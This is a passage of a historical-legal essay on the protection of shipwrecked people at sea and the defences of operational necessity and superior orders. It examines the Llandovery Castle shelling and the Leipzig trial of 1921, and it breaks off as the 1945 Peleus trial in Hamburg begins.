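# Killing shipwrecked survivors: the Llandovery Castle and Peleus trials, and whether a machine would recognise the orders as unlawful

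## The protection of the shipwrecked and the two excuses offered for breaking it

The law of war forbids attacking shipwrecked people who are not fighting, whether they are swimming, in a lifeboat or on a raft, and whatever uniform they wear. Two German submarine crews broke this rule in cases that military lawyers still cite. In June 1918 officers of U-86 sank the hospital ship *Llandovery Castle* and shelled its lifeboats, and in March 1944 men aboard U-852 fired for hours on the rafts of the Greek freighter *Peleus*. The German Supreme Court in Leipzig, the Reichsgericht, convicted two of the U-86 officers in 1921, and a British military court in Hamburg convicted five men from U-852 in 1945. Between them, the accused argued that the killing was necessary to protect the submarine and that a superior had ordered it. The same orders are now a test case for machines, because it is far from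 settled whether an image-recognition system or a language model would recognise them as unlawful.

### Who is shipwrecked, and what ends the protection

Article 8 of the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), known as Additional Protocol I, gives the fullest definition of shipwrecked persons. They are people, military or civilian, who are in peril on the water because of a misfortune affecting them, their vessel or their aircraft, and who commit no hostile act. Opinio Juris' *The Cyber “Shipwrecked” and the Second Geneva Convention* (2017) finds the same two conditions, peril and abstention from fighting, in the 2017 commentary on the Second Geneva Convention by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

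Article 12 of *Geneva Convention II*, the 1949 treaty on the victims of war at sea, covers "shipwreck from any cause", including aircraft that come down on the water. It therefore covers survivors whose ship was torpedoed by the same submarine that now has them in view. The Opinio Juris essay argues that the crew of a warship disabled by a cyberattack could qualify too.

Survivors lose the protection if they commit a hostile act, such as firing a rifle from the raft. Otherwise, under Article 8, they keep their shipwrecked status during their rescue and until they acquire another status, typically that of prisoner of war. The definition depends only on what people are doing now. A rescued sailor may well be crewing another ship within a month, but nothing in Article 8 allows an enemy to shoot him in the water for that reason.

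The wider term *hors de combat* (French for "out of the fight") covers everyone who is no longer a lawful target because they cannot fight or have given up fighting. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I lists people in the enemy's power, people who clearly express an intention to surrender, and people too wounded or sick to defend themselves. They lose the protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. The list omits shipwreck, but Article 3 of the 1949 Convention, which sets minimum standards for civil wars, refers to people placed hors de combat by sickness, wounds, detention "or any other cause", and lawyers commonly use the term for the shipwrecked too.

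Trying to escape ends the protection under Article 41, but Article 8 mentions only hostility, so survivors who row away from a surfaced submarine remain shipwrecked under Article 8. Article 41 also protects anyone who "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as hors de combat, so an attacker is still bound by the rule if he fails to notice what he should have recognised.

### The rule in 1918 and 1944

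Hague Convention X of 1907, the treaty in force during both world wars, is a weak basis for a murder charge. In the text that the U.S. State Department published, Article 16 requires both sides, after every engagement and "so far as military interests permit", to look for the shipwrecked and protect them against pillage and ill-treatment. Article 14 makes shipwrecked enemies who fall into a belligerent's hands prisoners of war. No article expressly bans firing on people in the water. Article 18 also applied the Convention only if every belligerent was a party to it, so one that was not could end its application to all the others.

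The ban on killing survivors came from other rules. The regulations on land warfare adopted at The Hague the same year forbade killing an enemy who had laid down his arms, or no longer had means of defence, and had surrendered. They also forbade declaring that no quarter would be given, meaning that the attacker would take no prisoners. The Institute of International Law's *Manual of the Laws of Naval War* (1913) applied both prohibitions to war at sea, and also forbade sinking a surrendered ship before taking off its crew. The Institute was an association of scholars and its manual was not binding, but it is decent evidence of what specialists thought the custom was five years before U-86 opened fire.

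This evidence has a gap, because the prohibition protects enemies who have surrendered, and people in a lifeboat have usually had no chance to surrender. Applying it to them requires an argument by analogy, which the Reichsgericht accepted in 1921. The analogy is strong because a swimmer has no rifle, while the land rule protects even a soldier who could pick his up again.

Before the *Peleus* was sunk, states added one relevant text, the London Procès-Verbal of 1936. It forbade submarines to sink a merchant ship before putting its passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship resisted or refused to stop. Both sides in the Second World War widely disregarded this rule. It also covered only the sinking, not any shooting afterwards, so in 1944, as in 1918, the prohibition on killing survivors rested mainly on custom.

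### The rule since 1949

Under Article 12 of the 1949 *Geneva Convention II*, wounded, sick and shipwrecked members of the armed forces at sea "shall be respected and protected in all circumstances", so the duty to protect them no longer depends on their surrender. Article 10 of Additional Protocol I extends the same protection to all the shipwrecked, including civilians, whichever side they belong to. Article 40 of the Protocol prohibits ordering that there shall be no survivors. The Convention binds practically every state, and the Protocol binds most of them, though not the United States.

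The *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (1994) is a restatement of the law by experts whom the International Institute of Humanitarian Law brought together. It exempts life rafts and lifeboats from attack as long as they are innocently employed in their normal role, submit to inspection when required, and do not intentionally get in the way of combatants. A lifeboat that breaks those conditions may be attacked only if the attacker has no feasible way to divert or capture it and no other means of controlling it, the breach is grave enough to make the boat a military objective, and the expected harm to protected people is not out of proportion to the military gain. The manual is not a treaty, but the German Federal Ministry of Defence's *Law of Armed Conflict* (2013) notes that states and courts increasingly treat it as a reliable account of the law.

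### Sinking a ship, leaving its crew, attacking its crew

Arguments about these cases often run together three acts that the law treats quite differently.

Sinking a ship can be lawful. An enemy warship is a military objective, and IIHL treats merchant ships as civilian objects that can become military objectives through what they do. The same principles apply to submarines and surface ships. But Article 1 of Hague Convention X required belligerents to respect hospital ships. The men of U-86 therefore took part in two wrongs, the sinking and the shelling, each of which was wrong independently of the other.

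Failing to rescue the crew may also be lawful, depending on the circumstances. *Article 18* of the Second Geneva Convention (ICRC, 1949) requires the parties to take "all possible measures" after each engagement to search for and collect the shipwrecked. *The updated ICRC Commentary on the Second Geneva Convention* (Demeyere, Henckaerts, Hiemstra and colleagues, 2018) describes this as an obligation of conduct: each party must make a diligent effort in good faith, and what is possible depends on the situation. The parallel duty on land applies "at all times", but the drafters left those words out of the duty at sea because naval conditions can make a search impossible. A submarine may have to leave if it has no room below and enemy aircraft are approaching, but its commander must still consider other measures, such as giving the wreck's position to neutral ships or a humanitarian organisation.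 The commentary adds that satellites and drones now allow survivors to be counted more accurately from a distance, so a party can be expected to attempt more.

Of the three acts, attacking people in the water is the only one that the law never leaves to the commander's judgment of the situation, so long as they remain shipwrecked. The duty to rescue depends on what is feasible, so a commander may sometimes leave survivors to drown. The law can allow this without excusing a commander who shoots them, because it is always feasible to hold fire.

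### Operational necessity

Operational necessity is the defence that the accused had to commit a forbidden act to save his unit or complete its mission. A submarine commander can argue this with some force. Sinking a ship gives away his position, rafts and wreckage mark the spot for search aircraft, and he may see destroying every trace as the only way to get his crew home. The commander of U-852 argued along these lines. Whether the defence is available at all depends on the wording of the rule. Some rules allow for military need, as the 1907 duty to search did. Demeyere and colleagues point to another in the 1949 Convention, which protects small coastal rescue craft only "so far as operational requirements permit". Article 12 has no such phrase. The German Federal Ministry of Defence's manual states the general principle that the rules are already a compromise between military need and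 humanity, so necessity covers only measures that the law does not forbid. A commander who pleads necessity against a flat prohibition is therefore asking to reweigh that compromise by himself and in his own favour. The point was somewhat less clear in 1944, because the treaty then in force mentioned military interests and did not expressly ban firing on survivors.

### Superior orders

The plea of superior orders is the defence that the accused only did what a superior commanded. Necessity is an argument that the act itself was justified, whereas a subordinate who pleads orders can concede that the act was a crime and still say that the guilt belongs to the person who gave the command. The plea is appealing because armies punish disobedience. Green (1993), in *The Defence of Superior Orders in the Modern Law of Armed Conflict*, quotes the case of Axtell, who commanded the guard at the execution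 of Charles I and pleaded that he had to obey or die. The judges answered that obeying a traitorous command was treason. Green also observes that neither the Geneva Conventions nor their 1977 Protocols mention any defences. The *Draft additional protocols* had included an article on superior orders, but it was left out of the adopted text of Additional Protocol I. For most of the twentieth century, courts therefore had to rely on custom and national law, and there were three different tests they could apply.

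**Obedience always excuses.** Lassa Oppenheim, whose treatise was the leading English work on international law, wrote in 1906 that soldiers who break the laws of war on their government's orders are not war criminals and that the enemy may not punish them. A later edition gave as the reason that the law cannot punish a man for an act it compelled him to commit. The problem with this rule is that only those at the top are answerable, and they may be dead, missing or out of reach. Hersch Lauterpacht, a later editor of the treatise, reversed the passage in 1940.

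**Obedience is never a defence.** The charter of the Nuremberg tribunal adopted this rule in 1945 and allowed orders only as a reason for a lighter sentence. A tribunal at Breisach had already rejected the defence in 1474, when it tried and executed Peter of Hagenbach, a governor who said that he had no right to question the Duke of Burgundy's orders. The rule is simple to apply, but a court following it can convict a soldier who had no realistic way of knowing that the order was illegal.

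**Obedience to orders excuses a subordinate unless he knew the order was unlawful or its illegality was obvious.** A South African court gave the classic wording in *R. v. Smith* in 1900, after a killing in the Boer War. A soldier who honestly believes he is doing his duty has a defence unless the order was so "manifestly illegal" that he "must or ought to have known" it was unlawful. This means that an ordinary person in his position would recognise the illegality without legal advice. The 1884 British military manual gave the example of an order to fire on a peaceable bystander. Green regards this conditional test as the customary rule, but he doubts how well it works under fire, because a soldier who refuses may face a summary court martial on the spot and would take little comfort from knowing that his superior might later be tried for murder.

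The current treaty text is Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court. Under Article 33, an order does not relieve anyone of responsibility unless the accused was legally obliged to obey it, did not know it was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. The article declares orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity manifestly unlawful in every case, but does not do the same for war crimes. A court trying someone for killing shipwrecked survivors as a war crime would therefore have to decide whether the order was manifestly unlawful. American military doctrine already treats such an order as clearly illegal. Ney (2020), in *Brief Overview of the Law of War*, a memorandum from the Defense Department's general counsel, told all service members to refuse "clearly illegal orders", and the department's manual, as quoted in Briefly's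 *A US strike on a suspected drug boat*, gives an order to fire on the shipwrecked as an example.

An invented case shows how the three tests differ. Survivors in a lifeboat are sending a distress call by radio, which may also bring enemy aircraft. A submarine commander tells his gunner that the signal is a hostile act and orders him to fire. The gunner believes him and kills the survivors. A court later rules that calling for rescue is not a hostile act, so the killing was a war crime. The gunner goes free if obedience always excuses, but if it never does, he is guilty and can at most get a shorter sentence. Under the conditional test he probably goes free, because he did not know the order was illegal and the radio gave an ordinary sailor some reason to think it was lawful. If there were no radio and the gunner saw only people clinging to wreckage, he would be guilty under the conditional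 test, and the verdicts under the other two would not change.

A gunner who mistakes the lifeboat for an enemy patrol craft has misread the facts. That mistake may clear him under any of the three tests, because he never meant to fire on survivors.

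## The Llandovery Castle: the sinking, the shelling of the boats and the Leipzig trial

The *Llandovery Castle* was a British liner that carried troops until 1916, when the government fitted it out as a hospital ship to take sick and wounded Canadian soldiers home. The main record of its sinking is the Reichsgericht's judgment of July 1921. Claud Mullins, an English barrister who attended the trial with the British delegation, printed long passages of the judgment in a book that year, and B&C Staff Register, a website on the history of the shipping line, reproduces the chapter that contains them. The judges heard survivors from the ship and sailors from the submarine, and according to Mullins the two groups agreed on all the essential points.

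### The night of 27 June 1918

The ship was sailing from Halifax, Nova Scotia, to Liverpool with 258 people aboard: 164 crew, 80 officers and men of the Canadian medical corps, and 14 nurses. It carried no patients, troops or munitions. First Lieutenant Helmut Patzig, the commander of U-86, had been following it for a long time. At dusk the ship showed the lights prescribed for hospital ships, and the court found that Patzig knew by then at the latest that it was a hospital ship.

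Germany had authorised its submarines to attack hospital ships in 1917, but only in certain waters. *The Llandovery Castle Massacre* (Military History Now, 2024) lists these as the Mediterranean and a zone running from the English Channel to the North Sea. The *Llandovery Castle* was in the Atlantic, about 116 miles south-west of the Fastnet rock off Ireland. The Evening Post (1921), a New Zealand newspaper, put the ship nearly 300 miles from the prohibited area. An attack there broke the German navy's own orders as well as the Hague Convention, and the court found that Patzig knew he was acting against orders.

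Ludwig Dithmar, the first officer of the watch, and Popitz, a junior watch officer, were with Patzig in the conning tower. John Boldt, the second officer of the watch, was at the depth rudder. The Morning Post's *Leipzig Trials* reports Popitz's testimony that he and Dithmar both advised Patzig against firing because the ship was in waters where even Germany's proclamations left it safe. Patzig had intelligence reports that the Allies were moving troops and munitions in hospital ships, and he seems to have expected American airmen on this one. The court never learned why he suspected this particular ship. He hesitated, according to the Morning Post, and then gave the order to fire.

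The torpedo struck at about 9.30 p.m. and the ship sank in about ten minutes. The explosion put out the lights and wrecked the wireless, so nobody could send a distress call. It also destroyed some of the nineteen lifeboats. Others capsized as the crew lowered them, or went down with the ship. Sergeant Arthur Knight, who was in a boat with all fourteen nurses, later said that the sinking stern dragged it under and threw everyone into the water. He never saw the nurses again. The court concluded that three boats with people in them were still afloat after the ship sank: the captain's boat, boat No. 3, and a smaller one called the port cutter.

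Patzig now needed proof that the ship had been carrying something military, because nothing else could justify the attack, even to his own government. He surfaced and went from boat to boat. The captain's boat was pulling swimmers out of the water when he ordered it alongside. When it did not come at once, someone on the submarine fired a warning shot from a pistol and threatened to use the big gun. The ship's second officer, Chapman, testified that the boat had to leave men drowning to obey.

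Patzig accused the captain, Sylvester, of having eight American airmen aboard. Sylvester answered that he had only his crew and Canadian medical staff. Patzig's men then took Major Lyon, a doctor, out of the boat and accused him of being an airman, which he denied. As Lyon was leaving the submarine, one of its officers took him aside and advised him "to clear off at once". Sylvester reported a similar hint. Mullins was sure that this officer was Dithmar.

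U-86 moved off, then came back and ordered the same boat alongside again. This time Patzig asked about munitions, because the ship had gone down with a violent explosion. Chapman and the fourth officer, Barton, replied that the boilers had blown up. Patzig had now questioned a captain, a doctor and two ship's officers without finding evidence for his suspicions. At the trial, the German navy's expert conceded that nobody could tell a boiler explosion from a munitions explosion by sound.

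The submarine left and returned a third time, circling so close that the people in the captain's boat thought it was trying to run them down. They hoisted a sail to get away. Soon afterwards they saw gunfire. The first two shells passed over their boat, and then the gun fired in another direction. It fired twelve to fourteen shots in all. The muzzle flash and the flash of the bursting shell came almost together, which meant the target was very near the gun.

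The British destroyer *Lysander* found the captain's boat on the morning of 29 June, about 36 hours after the sinking. The 24 people in it were the only survivors, and the other 234 people from the ship died. A sloop and four American destroyers searched the area until the evening of 1 July, in good weather throughout. They found one empty lifeboat, which the court took to be the captain's, left adrift after the rescue.

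The guns killed fewer than half of the people who died. An ordinary lifeboat held up to 52 people and a cutter 23, so the two missing boats carried at most 75 people unless they were overloaded. The cutter had only six or seven people aboard when it left the ship. At least 159 people must therefore have died in some other way, most of them presumably in the sinking. Popitz also spoke of lighted rafts with survivors on them, and nobody knows what became of those.

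Popular accounts of the shooting go further than the court did. According to the introduction to U-boat Archive's *SM U-86*, a translation of the submarine's war diary, Patzig ran down all but one of the lifeboats and machine-gunned survivors. The Doughboy Foundation's *The Great War Atrocity That Changed War Crimes Prosecutions Forever* gives the same account. The court found that shells had destroyed two boats. It held that there was a suspicion of ramming but no conclusive evidence, and it left the question open because the two accused would not have been answerable for how Patzig steered.

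### Who was on deck, and what the men below understood

While Patzig was stopping the boats and questioning their occupants, part of the crew was on deck, and Popitz and the chief engineer, Knoche, took part in the interrogations. The crew was then ordered to prepare to dive and went below, but U-86 stayed on the surface before, during and after the firing.

Four men remained on deck: Patzig, Dithmar, Boldt and Meissner, a boatswain's mate who was there by special order. The Morning Post's correspondent understood from the witnesses that Meissner had gone below with the rest of the crew and that Patzig then sent for him. Meissner was the submarine's best gunner and normally worked the after gun in action, while Dithmar controlled the forward one. Meissner had died by the time of the trial, so the court never established who aimed or fired.

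The men below saw none of the firing. Popitz had gone down early to work out the position of the sinking and was lying in his bunk when he heard the gun. He assumed it was firing at the lifeboats, because there was no other enemy about. Knoche concluded the same but put it out of his mind, because he did not want to know what was happening on deck. When they talked about that night some days later, Patzig told Knoche that he could never do it again.

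By the next morning the whole crew was talking about the shelling. Morale was very low, and when U-86 later hit a mine and nearly sank, the men regarded it as a punishment for what had happened on 27 June. None of them had heard the order or seen a boat hit. They worked out what their officers were doing from the sound of the gun and from knowing that there were survivors in boats close by and no warship in sight, and they felt guilty about it. Their evidence shows that sailors could recognise the act from very little information, but it is limited because these men were not given an order that they had to judge or could refuse.

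Shortly after the firing, Patzig called the officers and crew to the control room and had them promise to keep silent. He told them he would answer to God and his own conscience for what had happened. Two captured British merchant officers were also on board, probably from the steamer *Atlantian*, whose first officer and radio operator Patzig had taken prisoner the day before. He made the two men promise silence until the end of the war, and both testified at Leipzig.

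He also falsified the submarine's records. The U-boat Archive's translation shows that his diary for that patrol is otherwise frank and detailed. He noted using 56 shells on a small Norwegian sailing ship, and he criticised his own errors in attacking a convoy. On 22 June he recorded letting a Belgian relief steamer pass unexamined because it carried the prescribed markings, so he knew what such markings meant. For 27 June, the day of the sinking, he entered only the weather, his course, his noon position and his intention to continue south. The next day's entry is about a flooded diesel engine. On the chart he drew a track far from the place of the sinking. As a result the German Admiralty knew nothing about the attack, and when Britain protested through Spain, the German government denied that any submarine had sunk the ship.

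### How the case came to Leipzig

The Treaty of Versailles gave the Allies the right to try Germans accused of war crimes before their own military tribunals. In early 1920 they handed over a long list of suspects. The German government replied that it was too unstable to survive an attempt to arrest many of them, and offered to have the Reichsgericht try the suspects instead. The Allies tentatively agreed and sent 45 cases as an experiment, six of them British. Neuner (2014), in *When Justice Is Left to the Losers*, counts twelve trials of seventeen accused between January 1921 and July 1922, with ten convictions.

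Britain had asked only for Patzig. His home was thought to be in Danzig, which the peace treaty had separated from Germany, and the court recorded that his whereabouts were unknown. The Morning Post's reporter wrote scornfully that his Danzig address was perfectly well known. German law did not allow a criminal trial without the accused present, so the court could not try him.

Dithmar and Boldt stood trial because of a German search for evidence against Patzig. Investigators questioned the crew of U-86, found that the British charges were true, and arrested the two watch officers on their own initiative. They then asked Britain to send its lawyers and witnesses back to Leipzig. The case was unusual among the British ones because no foreign government had demanded that these two men be tried, which is a reason to take the verdict seriously.

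The hearing opened on 12 July 1921 with a charge of murder. Dithmar, who was still in the navy, came in uniform, while Boldt had retired and wore an overcoat with his Iron Cross pinned to it. Dominion's *War Criminals’ Trial* (1921) reported from Leipzig that both refused to answer any question about what had happened after the torpedoing, because they had promised Patzig to say nothing. However, the Doughboy Foundation quotes Boldt as testifying that his commander's orders were law and that he was not guilty. Both reports can be right if Boldt made a general statement and then declined to give details, and the court did complain of the men's silence "on essential points". Because of that silence, neither man ever described the order he received, and nobody knows what words Patzig used.

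### How the court concluded that the boats were the target

No witness had seen a shell hit a lifeboat. Only four men could have said what the gun was aimed at. Two were defendants who stayed silent, one was a fugitive and one was dead. The judges therefore had to infer the target from several kinds of evidence.

The gunfire seemed to be aimed at the boats, because the target was close and neither the survivors nor the crew knew of any other vessel nearby. Corvette-Captain Saalwächter, the naval expert, suggested that Patzig might have believed he was facing small British warships, a submarine's worst enemy. He also suggested that wreckage shooting up from the sunken ship might have smashed the missing boats. The court rejected all his theories. The first is also hard to reconcile with Patzig's conduct. A commander who thinks a warship has found him has every reason to dive, but U-86 stayed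 where it was, though it was ready to dive.

The disappearance of the boats was more direct evidence. They had rowed clear of the sinking ship, the sea was calm, and the captain's boat came through the same two nights without trouble, but five warships found no trace of the other two. The judges added that German submarine crews were known to be efficient and were unlikely to have missed at such short range. This argument rests on probability, but if the shelling did not sink them, two seaworthy boats must have vanished in fine weather without any other apparent cause, on the same night that someone was firing at something close to them.

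Patzig's concealment of the sinking also suggested that he had fired on the lifeboats. An officer who had beaten off a warship would have recorded it in his log, but Patzig left the sinking out of his, drew a false track and swore everyone to secrecy. The defence could reply that he did all this to hide the torpedoing, which was itself illegal. The judges answered that Patzig must have known the crew believed he had shelled the lifeboats, yet he did not use the meeting in the control room to tell them what the gun had really been firing at.

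The court also held the defendants' silence against them. It reasoned that if the promise covered only the torpedoing, Patzig would have found a way to release them from it once their careers and liberty were at stake. It also reasoned that they would surely have given an innocent explanation for the shooting if there had been one. This is the weakest of the court's inferences, and courts in many countries today could not draw it. The verdict does not seem to need it, because the gunfire, the missing boats and the crew's beliefs all support the same conclusion.

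Defence counsel spent much of their effort calling witnesses to say that Britain had used hospital ships for troops and had itself fired on German survivors. The navy appears to have helped assemble this material, since the Bundesarchiv's *Unterlagen für die Beweisaufnahme vor dem Reichsgericht im Leipzig im Fall Boldt/Dithmar* (1921) is a file from the naval command office with witnesses on these two subjects. One former submarine officer described how a British decoy ship had sunk U-41 and then tried to ram the boat he had climbed into. A former prisoner had seen hundreds of men in uniform boarding the *Llandovery Castle* at Tilbury, but he was apparently unaware that British army medical staff wore much the same khaki as the infantry.

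The presiding judge had refused to summon these witnesses, but the rules obliged the court to hear them once the defence brought them in directly. The court gave their evidence no weight. Even if all of it had been true, it could have been relevant only to whether Patzig had some excuse for torpedoing the ship, and the prosecutor said in his speech that the trial was not about the legality of the torpedoing.

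Two witnesses from the navy did not help the defence. Vice-Admiral von Trotha said that submarine commanders had come to believe that no feeling of humanity should hold them back, and that it never occurred to them that they might be punished for doing their duty. He had not been in court and did not know the details of the charge. When he heard them, he could only say that he could not imagine how such a thing had happened. Saalwächter praised the accused for keeping their word to Patzig and doubted that they could have disobeyed him, but he admitted that nothing justified firing on helpless men adrift at sea.

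### Aiding manslaughter

The prosecutor asked the court to convict Dithmar and Boldt of attempted murder and sentence them to four years' hard labour. He did not think the evidence proved that the shells had killed anyone, and he treated the three officers as jointly responsible, whoever had fired. On 16 July the court disagreed with him on nearly every point. It found that the gunfire had killed the people in two boats, that the killing was manslaughter, not murder, and that Dithmar and Boldt were accessories to it.

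As the UN War Crimes Commission pointed out in its *Law Reports Vol 11*, the court based its whole judgment on German criminal law and used international law at one step. A soldier who kills an enemy in war is not guilty of homicide, because his state wants the killing done. But the state wants it only within the limits set by international law. Outside those limits, the ordinary law of homicide applies to him as to anyone else.

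Murder differed from manslaughter in requiring deliberation. The judges thought that Patzig decided to destroy the boats only after his search for evidence had failed. He had torpedoed a marked hospital ship expecting to prove that it was a fraud, and he had been wrong. The judges supposed he was afraid that the news would damage Germany's relations with other powers and might even bring neutral states into the war. He had to decide quickly, under the constant strain of submarine service, and "may very well have done the deed in a moment of excitement". The New York Times' *4 Years for Sinking a Hospital Ship* (1921) described this reason as the "impulse of the moment".

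The finding that Patzig acted without deliberation is the least convincing part of the judgment. Between the last interrogation and the first shot, the crew went below on the pretence of a dive, the best gunner came or stayed on deck by special order, and the submarine moved about for some time. The motive the court gave Patzig also involved a calculation about neutral powers, which fits poorly with a fit of excitement. Mullins noticed that if it was Dithmar who told Lyon to clear off at once, Dithmar already knew what was coming during the questioning, so Patzig's intention cannot have been sudden. But the judges had no direct knowledge of Patzig's character or state of mind, and where they could not establish deliberation they decided in the defendants' favour.

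The judges made a similar choice about the two officers. They held that the decision had been Patzig's and that nobody had shown that Dithmar and Boldt shared his purpose or wanted anyone dead. The two had helped him carry it out, which made them accessories. In newspaper reports of the oral ruling, the presiding judge said more bluntly that both men took part in the firing. There was some evidence for this. The Morning Post mentions that Boldt had hurt his hand that night and that the crew thought he had done so by accident while helping with the guns. When counsel hinted that Meissner had probably done the shooting, the judge told him that blaming a dead man would not get rid of the affair.

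The plea of superior orders failed because the court held that Dithmar and Boldt knew the order was criminal, but it counted in their favour at sentencing. The judges wrote that refusing a commander on a submarine would have taken unusual resolve, and that it was humanly understandable that officers with a lifelong habit of obedience had not done so. They weighed this against the killing of defenceless shipwrecked people, which they considered an extreme moral wrong that had damaged the fleet's reputation. Each man received four years' imprisonment, without the hard labour the prosecutor wanted. The court dismissed Dithmar from the service and took away Boldt's right to wear an officer's uniform. It refused to deduct time already spent in custody because of their conduct during the trial.

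Many people abroad thought the sentence absurdly light, and the other Leipzig cases support that view. In Neuner's table of the trials, the longest sentence, five years, went to a man convicted of plunder, and a second plunderer received four years, the same as Dithmar and Boldt. Sir Ernest Pollock, the British Solicitor General, was also disappointed by the terms, but he thought the convictions mattered more because a German court had accepted British witnesses' evidence and had said publicly that German officers committed such crimes.

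### Escape, acquittal and amnesty

Neither man served his sentence. In December 1921 The Spectator's *The Leipzig Trials* reported that Boldt had escaped, "perhaps with the connivance of his gaolers". Dithmar escaped from a different prison. Opposition to the verdict was strong in the navy. A volume of legal and military opinions appeared in Berlin in 1922 with the question of whether the judgment was a mistake in its title.

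Neuner has traced what the German authorities did next, which most accounts of the case omit or barely mention. In March 1926 President Hindenburg, who had himself been on the Allied list of suspects, offered to consider a pardon if the two fugitives gave themselves up. The Minister of Justice, Wilhelm Marx, refused to countersign. That July their lawyers asked the Reichsgericht to reopen the case. A different panel of the court, the Fifth Senate, agreed without giving reasons and suspended what remained of the sentences. In the same month it suspended the arrest warrant against Patzig, explaining in two sentences that there was no urgent suspicion against him.

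On 4 May 1928 the Fifth Senate, in closed session, quashed the 1921 judgment and acquitted both men, who also received compensation for their time in detention. According to the U-boat Archive, the ground was that the commander alone was responsible. If so, the Senate reversed the 1921 court on the point for which lawyers remember the case. That reasoning would also fit badly with the Senate's own 1926 decision, because a court surely has reason to suspect a commander of a killing for which he bears the whole responsibility.

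The case against Patzig was still formally open. The German Foreign Office had resisted attempts to close it because it worried about the reaction in Britain. In October 1930 parliament widened a 1928 amnesty law to include politically motivated killings, and on 20 March 1931 the Fourth Senate ended the proceedings under the new provision. No court ever tried Patzig. He reported to the navy when the Second World War began and from 1940 commanded a submarine again. Neuner found no sign that he committed further crimes, and the Allies brought no case against him after 1945.

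The acquittals had little effect on the judgment's reputation outside Germany. After 1945, prosecutors and defence lawyers both quoted the 1921 ruling in many Allied war crimes trials, as the *Law Reports Vol 11* record, although the court that issued it had struck it down long before. Its authority in those trials came from its reasoning about obedience.

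## The Peleus: five hours of firing and five accused

In October 1945 a British military court in Hamburg tried five men from another German submarine, U-852, and heard long quotations from the Leipzig judgment. Unlike at Leipzig, the commander was among the accused, and all five gave evidence. The trial is therefore a much better record of what the men on deck believed they were doing, but less is known about the judges' thinking because they gave no reasons for their verdict.

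### The night of 13 March 1944

U-852 left Kiel for the Indian Ocean in January 1944 under Heinz Eck, who was 27. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Live Men Do Tell Tales* (1952), it spent 14 to 16 hours a day under water. At dusk on 13 March, in the mid-Atlantic, Eck saw a steamer about 2,000 yards away through the periscope. It was the *Peleus*, a Greek freighter on charter to the British Ministry of War Transport, sailing empty from Freetown to South America. Eck surfaced, followed it until dark and fired two torpedoes from about 500 yards. Both hit at 19.40, according to the entry *Peleus* in an online register of U-boat attacks, and the ship sank quickly.

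The official account of the trial, in the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Law Reports of Trials of War Criminals* (1947), lists a crew of 35: 18 Greeks, eight Britons, three Chinese, two Egyptians, and one man each from Aden, Russia, Chile and Poland. The register adds four British gunners. The prosecutor told the court that most of the crew had apparently got into the water and reached two rafts or pieces of wreckage. Bennett (2011), in *The 1942 Laconia Order*, writes that possibly 15 men survived the sinking. Nobody established exactly how many died during or after the shooting, but only three men lived, so the toll was about a dozen on Bennett's figure and higher on the prosecutor's account.

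In the dark Eck could see small lights on the water and hear people shouting and whistling. He had pistols and machine guns brought on deck. He later said this was a precaution, because he had heard of submarines lost through the presence of survivors. He then steered up to a raft and had his chief engineer, Hans Richard Lenz, question one of the men on it, the third officer of the *Peleus*, about convoy routes, the number of ships in Freetown and air escorts. In Bennett's account, two men came aboard. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's article, Lenz took the officer's life belt, told him to jump back to the raft and said that help would surely come the next day.

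U-852 moved off, then turned round because Eck had decided to destroy the rafts and floating wreckage. Antonios Liossis, a Greek officer with 21 years at sea, had been on the bridge when the torpedoes hit. He had clung to a hatch cover before he and another Greek reached a raft with a Russian on it. They lashed it to a second raft, which held three more men. They watched U-852 leave and come back. Someone on the submarine hailed them, and then a machine gun opened fire. The men tried to press themselves into the shallow hollow in the raft's surface while a searchlight moved over the water.

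The rafts had a buoyant filling, so bullets did not sink them, and Eck ordered his men to throw hand grenades as well. The U.S. Naval Institute's article also reports that the submarine rammed the rafts repeatedly, which the Commission's summary of the evidence does not mention. The article is useful for the outward events, but it offers no evidence for its claims that Eck craved revenge and reacted with "gleeful hysteria" when the torpedoes struck.

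U-852 left at about one in the morning. According to the Commission's report, the firing lasted about five hours, and according to Bennett, the submarine cruised through the wreckage for five hours after the questioning. If the register's time for the torpedoes is right, the whole stay lasted only about five hours and twenty minutes, so the firing was probably somewhat shorter than either account suggests. Before or after leaving, Eck spoke to the crew over the loudspeaker because he sensed that morale was low. He said he had made the decision with a heavy heart, and that if they were "influenced by too much sympathy", they should also think of their wives and children dying in air raids at home.

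Four men on the rafts were still alive. One of them, the third officer, later died after being nursed by a British seaman. On 20 April, 38 days after the sinking, the Portuguese steamer *Alexandre Silva* picked up Liossis, a Greek seaman and the British seaman and took them to Angola. The U.S. Naval Institute's article gives the number rescued as four, but the prosecutor and the register both give three, and the court had affidavits from three.

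### From the Somali coast to Hamburg

Less than two weeks after the rescue, on 2 May 1944, a British Wellington bomber caught U-852 off the Horn of Africa and damaged it with depth charges. Five more aircraft joined the attack. Eck ran the submarine aground in Somalia, where its wreck was blown apart on 3 May. The *List of all U-boats* gives seven dead and 59 survivors, all of whom became prisoners. Nobody had destroyed the log, which recorded that U-852 had torpedoed a ship on 13 March in roughly the position where the *Peleus* went down.

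Unlike Patzig, who had kept his sinking out of his war diary, Eck made a written record of his after spending hours trying to remove its traces from the sea. This fits his claim that he was hiding from aircraft and not from his superiors or a future court. The support is modest, because the note that the prosecutor described concerned the torpedoing, which Eck had no reason to conceal from the German navy. It does not show that he was equally open about the shooting.

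The British therefore had the submarine, its log, its commander and most of its crew before the war ended. Eck made a statement in June 1944. Lenz gave his captors a full account of his own part. Five other members of the crew said they had seen the other four accused firing a machine gun and throwing grenades towards the rafts, and they repeated their evidence in court. The press withheld their names at the prosecutor's request.

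### A court that gave no reasons

The trial ran from 17 to 20 October 1945 in the Curiohaus, a teachers' association hall undamaged by the bombing. It was the first of 188 British military trials in the building, according to KZ-Gedenkstätte Neuengamme's *The Curiohaus Trials in Hamburg*. A British brigadier presided over six other officers, two each from the British army, the British navy and the Greek navy. The rules called for a naval officer, if one was available, when the accused were sailors, and allowed Allied officers to make up as much as half of the court, not counting the president. The Greek officers were included because the ship and 18 of its crew were Greek, but the court was legally British.

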